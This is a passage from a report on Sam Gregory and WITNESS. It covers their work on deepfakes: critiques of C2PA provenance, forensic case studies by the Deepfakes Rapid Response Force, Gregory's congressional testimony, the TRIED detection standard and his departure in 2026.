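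On balance, WITNESS's decision to join looks right, mainly because a boycott would have been unlikely to stop Adobe or Microsoft from building the standard. Activists might also have lost the rule that identity must be optional. WITNESS still raised concerns as a member. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses seven hostile scenarios to show how provenance systems could expose people's identities, build profiles of their behaviour and assist surveillance. However, WITNESS has not obtained any power to make a company follow the guidance.

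### Outside criticism and adoption

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, made a similar point about enforcement in a September 2025 report on C2PA. The specifications allow people to redact data and call for developers to make participation voluntary, but a company's product could override these protections. Some of C2PA's users also want creators' names always attached to their work to protect their ownership, which may suit an illustrator but could endanger someone filming the police.

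*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security study, included the first analysis of C2PA's core protocols by formal methods, which use mathematics to test whether a system has the properties its designers claim. It concluded that C2PA fails to meet its security goals and is unreliable where the stakes are high. Gregory had mostly worried that people would trust a working system too much. If the study is right, an activist who wants to use her footage in court could risk her privacy and still not get dependable proof.

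Many of the companies that could make C2PA universal support it. By June 2025 they included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony, and JPEG Trust, a related standard for images, and ISO 22144, a forthcoming international standard, were already drawing on its specifications. Rose observed in his Poynter article that use lags well behind this support, and Tech Policy Press warns that the technology companies could lose interest, leaving news organisations unable to sustain C2PA by themselves. Slow adoption ought to delay the harm that Gregory feared most, because viewers are unlikely to distrust a video for lacking a record when most videos lack one. But the taskforce rated that harm as highly likely even in the first stage of adoption.

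## What did he do as executive director of WITNESS, and what has he done since?

WITNESS announced Gregory's appointment as executive director on 4 April 2023, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (2023). He succeeded Yvette Alberdingk-Thijm, who had led the organisation for 15 years. Gregory was already directing WITNESS's programmes and strategy when the board chose him after a worldwide search, for which it had hired a recruitment firm.

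The appointment came with a new strategy called "Fortify the Truth". In WITNESS's *Introducing Sam Gregory, our new Executive Director*, Gregory recalled that the organisation had started by giving cameras to activists. He now wanted activists to decide how to use new tools and to have a central say in the development of technologies that could hurt or help them.

This continued earlier work more than the slogan suggests, since Prepare, Don't Panic was already five years old. The main change seems to have been that more of WITNESS's work concerned AI. WITNESS held "Fortifying the Truth" workshops in Africa, Latin America, the Asia-Pacific region and Brazil, and its *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* lists submissions on AI to the White House science office, the European Commission and a House of Lords committee. The older work continued too. In 2026 WITNESS supported young Indigenous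 Brazilians learning to document their territories on video.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

In March 2023, a month before Gregory's appointment, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which provides expert opinions on suspicious recordings. According to his biography at Tech Policy Press, Gregory initiated it. Journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights workers send in files they suspect are fake, or genuine ones that somebody has dismissed as fake. The service isn't open to everyone, and WITNESS warned in its *Expression of interest*, a form for people who wanted to join as contributors or forensic experts, that any expansion depended on its own resources and its partners' capacity.

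WITNESS passes each file to specialists in media forensics at universities and companies. About 40 specialists took part in the pilot, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Some decline files that are too poor in quality. Several teams may examine the same file, each using its own detection software and judgement. In a third of cases, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, they also used other methods, such as checking the metadata, examining the content themselves or tracking the accounts connected with it. WITNESS then explains the findings to the fact-checker in plain language, including anything that made the tools less reliable.

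According to the 2025 overview, the best source of figures on the Force, audio made up 64 per cent of the cases, video 31 per cent and still images 5 per cent. Africa, Asia and Europe each supplied 28 to 30 per cent, and Latin America the rest. The tools gave no reliable result in 36 per cent of cases, most often because the file was low quality or heavily compressed. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* mentions "over 40" real-world cases, so 36 per cent is probably about fifteen files. The Force takes on some of the hardest cases, so the tools would presumably fail less often on ordinary ones.

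The overview doesn't divide the files into real and fake. A breakdown would let others check Gregory's statement to Congress in November 2023 that the liar's dividend accounted for the largest share of incidents in this work.

In May 2023 a recording appeared of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, amid rumours that he was dead. Social media users wondered whether AI had made it, but an analysis that WITNESS arranged found it very likely authentic. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Experts from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force confirmed that it was real but found it hard to provide evidence that nobody had manipulated it.

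### Two recordings from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the Tamil Nadu state leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan of the rival DMK, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated" and cited AI-made songs to show how easily anyone could fake a voice. Annamalai then released a much clearer 56-second clip in which Thiagarajan seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP, but Thiagarajan rejected that recording too.

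The news site Rest of World sent both clips to the Force for *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), and three teams tested them. Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II collected 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's genuine speech from YouTube and measured how far each clip differed from it. The clear clip stayed within their threshold throughout, while the noisy one started within it but later exceeded it, which the noise could explain.

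DeepMedia, a company that both generates and detects synthetic media, also judged the clear clip authentic. Its experts thought that current text-to-speech systems would struggle to produce such a convincing southern Indian accent in English, and its software rated the clip authentic with 87 per cent confidence. DeepMedia reached no conclusion on the noisy clip. Reality Defender, another detection company, called the noisy clip "very likely fake", partly because several words had dropped out as if a voice converter had failed on them. It found the clear clip likely authentic, noting the filler words and changes of emotion.

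So the minister's denial was probably false for one recording and might have been true for the other. The teams' agreement on the clear clip is fairly strong evidence because they used different methods. But DeepMedia's argument about the accent depended on what generators could do in 2023, and it weakens as generators improve. A newspaper that consulted only one team about the noisy clip could in good faith have printed "very likely fake" or "inconclusive", depending on the team.

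### What he asked of Congress

Gregory testified on 12 September 2023 at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on transparency in AI. In his written statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600*, he asked legislators to consult the communities that AI affects before choosing any system of watermarks or provenance, and to prohibit such systems from including personal data by default. He asked them to promote a standard way of disclosing that AI had made something, while leaving provenance tools optional for other media. He also asked for a comprehensive privacy law, with ways for people to keep their work out of training data, and for investment in detection tools that people around the world could use.

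He argued that viewers can't be the main defence. Advice to count fingers or look for other visual errors works only until the next generation of tools, so everyone in the "pipeline" has to share responsibility, from the companies that train models to the platforms that distribute the results. He also objected to regulation based only on risk, because it lets companies decide much of what counts as risky, and they may overlook the people already most exposed to harm.

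On 8 November he appeared before a House Oversight subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (Gregory, 2023), he argued that provenance systems should protect privacy, let people opt in or out depending on the type of media, and be hard for authoritarian governments to weaponize. He said the public needs to know how AI contributed to a picture, but that this doesn't require knowing who made it. He accepted that the law might require disclosure of AI-generated content in specific cases, but argued that provenance should otherwise be optional.

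He told the committee that audiences could be misled if they treated provenance data as a sign of truth. A foreign state broadcaster could attach impeccable data to dishonest journalism, while a citizen journalist might have good reasons of safety or access for attaching none to a genuine video.

He also said that, even in the best case, a combination of detection techniques was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90 per cent accuracy across the different kinds of synthetic media. Public use of free online detectors had increased doubt about real footage. He still wanted Congress to fund detection research, because journalists and election officials needed the tools and the skills to interpret their results. WITNESS calls the shortage of these tools and skills a "detection equity gap".

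Gregory made a similar case to a general audience in a TED talk, *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, which WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists among its resources. He adds little on policy beyond the testimony and emphasizes the danger that realistic deepfakes will lead people to dismiss reality.

### What has become law or company practice

American federal law has made progress on sexual deepfakes, a harm Gregory described to both committees, though none of his five requests dealt with removing them. Since 19 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission has enforced a law requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), a company blog, puts the civil penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. The European Union went further and on 2 December 2026 began prohibiting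 AI systems used to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

His requests on provenance have had more mixed results. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok now use C2PA. This is a partial, voluntary adoption of the standard disclosure he wanted. The EU has been drafting a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and WITNESS contributed as a member of two working groups.

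In the United States, WITNESS has turned to state policy. In August 2026 it supported a California bill on AI transparency, SB 1000, while recommending changes. In November, according to its *News and Events*, it was still calling for stronger privacy protections in California and New York. Gregory had raised the question of personal data with the Senate three years earlier, and it was evidently still unsettled.

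Access to deepfake detection has improved mainly for prominent people. In November 2026 TikTok launched a tool that finds AI-generated content using a person's likeness without consent, so they can report it. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) says the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers. Gregory had asked for help for people with far fewer resources, such as local journalists and human-rights defenders.

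### A standard for detectors

In April 2025 WITNESS published *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a standard for judging detection tools written by two of its staff and short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. Developers usually report a tool's accuracy on test files, which tend to be cleaner than the files fact-checkers receive. *TRIED* has six criteria: whether a tool copes with real-world files, explains its results, is accessible to its intended users, works fairly across languages and groups, stays up to date, and fits into a wider verification process.

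Cases from the Force show why each of these matters. Detectors failed on a walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war because radio recordings often have different frequencies from the audio in the training data. Tools that compare a voice with known samples, as the Naples team did for Thiagarajan, didn't work for a local journalist in Venezuela because there was too little public material to compare. In Mexico, journalists tried several public detectors on an original photograph and a deepfake, and one detector identified the original as manipulated. A fact-checker couldn't use one voice-recognition tool because it required knowledge of Python.

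Some of the recommendations are unusually specific. Developers should plan a tool's retirement before they release it, so that an outdated detector doesn't stay online giving wrong answers. They should avoid labels such as "real" and "fake", and explain what a confidence score means. They should also disclose what kinds of data they trained on, but keep the exact datasets and methods from forgers.

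The TRIED benchmark works as a checklist. It has no common set of test files and no pass mark, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same tool. WITNESS asks standards bodies to set minimum requirements, which would reduce this problem. After the Force received noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of its expert teams updated their detection models to handle background sound.

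### Video generators and altered photographs

When WITNESS launched TRIED, Gregory said that detection had not kept pace with "great leaps in the realism of AI generation," citing Google's video generator, Veo. In his view, poor detectors make it easier both to spread AI falsehoods and to deny what is real.

That December, his staff reported in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) that suspected AI videos had risen sharply, especially after the release of Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. A video of a fake news anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum was among the most convincing AI news videos the Force had seen. Many detectors look for faces, so they are ineffective on explosions and fires, the footage that matters most in a war. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Somebody had filmed it from a monitor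 playing CCTV footage, which stripped out the metadata and obscured the traces that detectors need.

Still images were difficult to assess because forgers can use AI to replace one small area of an otherwise untouched photograph, and such changes are exceptionally hard to detect. Wojciak and anlen cite a picture of Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development and one of Ukrainian children holding signs linked to the Azov military unit.

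Ordinary editing can cause the opposite mistake. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged AI manipulation in video evidence from a legal proceeding against protesters. The experts found only blurred sections and a red circle added to mark a key area. A court that relied on the software alone might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Wojciak and anlen also write that false claims of AI generation are increasing even faster than AI manipulation. This agrees with what Gregory told Congress in 2023, but they give no counts for either. The Force's cases couldn't show which is increasing faster, because they depend on what its partners choose to send.

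### Honours and departure

In April 2024 Gregory passed the oral examination for a doctorate by published work at the University of Westminster, without corrections. He had submitted articles and reports from 2007 to 2022 with a commentary connecting them. The external examiner, Stuart Allan of Cardiff University, called the overall quality "exemplary" (CAMRI, *Congratulations to Samuel Gregory on successfully passing his PhD Viva*, 2024).

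Also in 2024, WITNESS, then led by Gregory, received the first Peabody Award for Global Impact for its use of media technologies to defend human rights. In 2025 he was the Gruber Distinguished Lecturer at Yale.

On 23 July 2026, WITNESS announced that Gregory would step down on 28 August. WITNESS gave no reason in the notice. Gregory said in it that he was proud of what the organisation had built and would support it "from a different vantage point".

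WITNESS launched the Brazilian version of the Response Force after Gregory left. It announced the project on 24 September, shortly before the country's October elections, and described it as the first regional adaptation of the model. Earlier in the year, the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos in which invented voters gave their opinions of two presidential candidates. Together, the videos had millions of views.

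The board planned an external search for an interim director and in October appointed one of its own members, Polly Fields, who gave up her seat to take the job. Fields founded the Dropbox Foundation. As co-chair of the WITNESS board in 2023, she signed the announcement of Gregory's appointment. She leads the organisation while the board looks for a permanent director.

Gregory is now a visiting scholar at American University, according to his Tech Policy Press biography. He also sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian.
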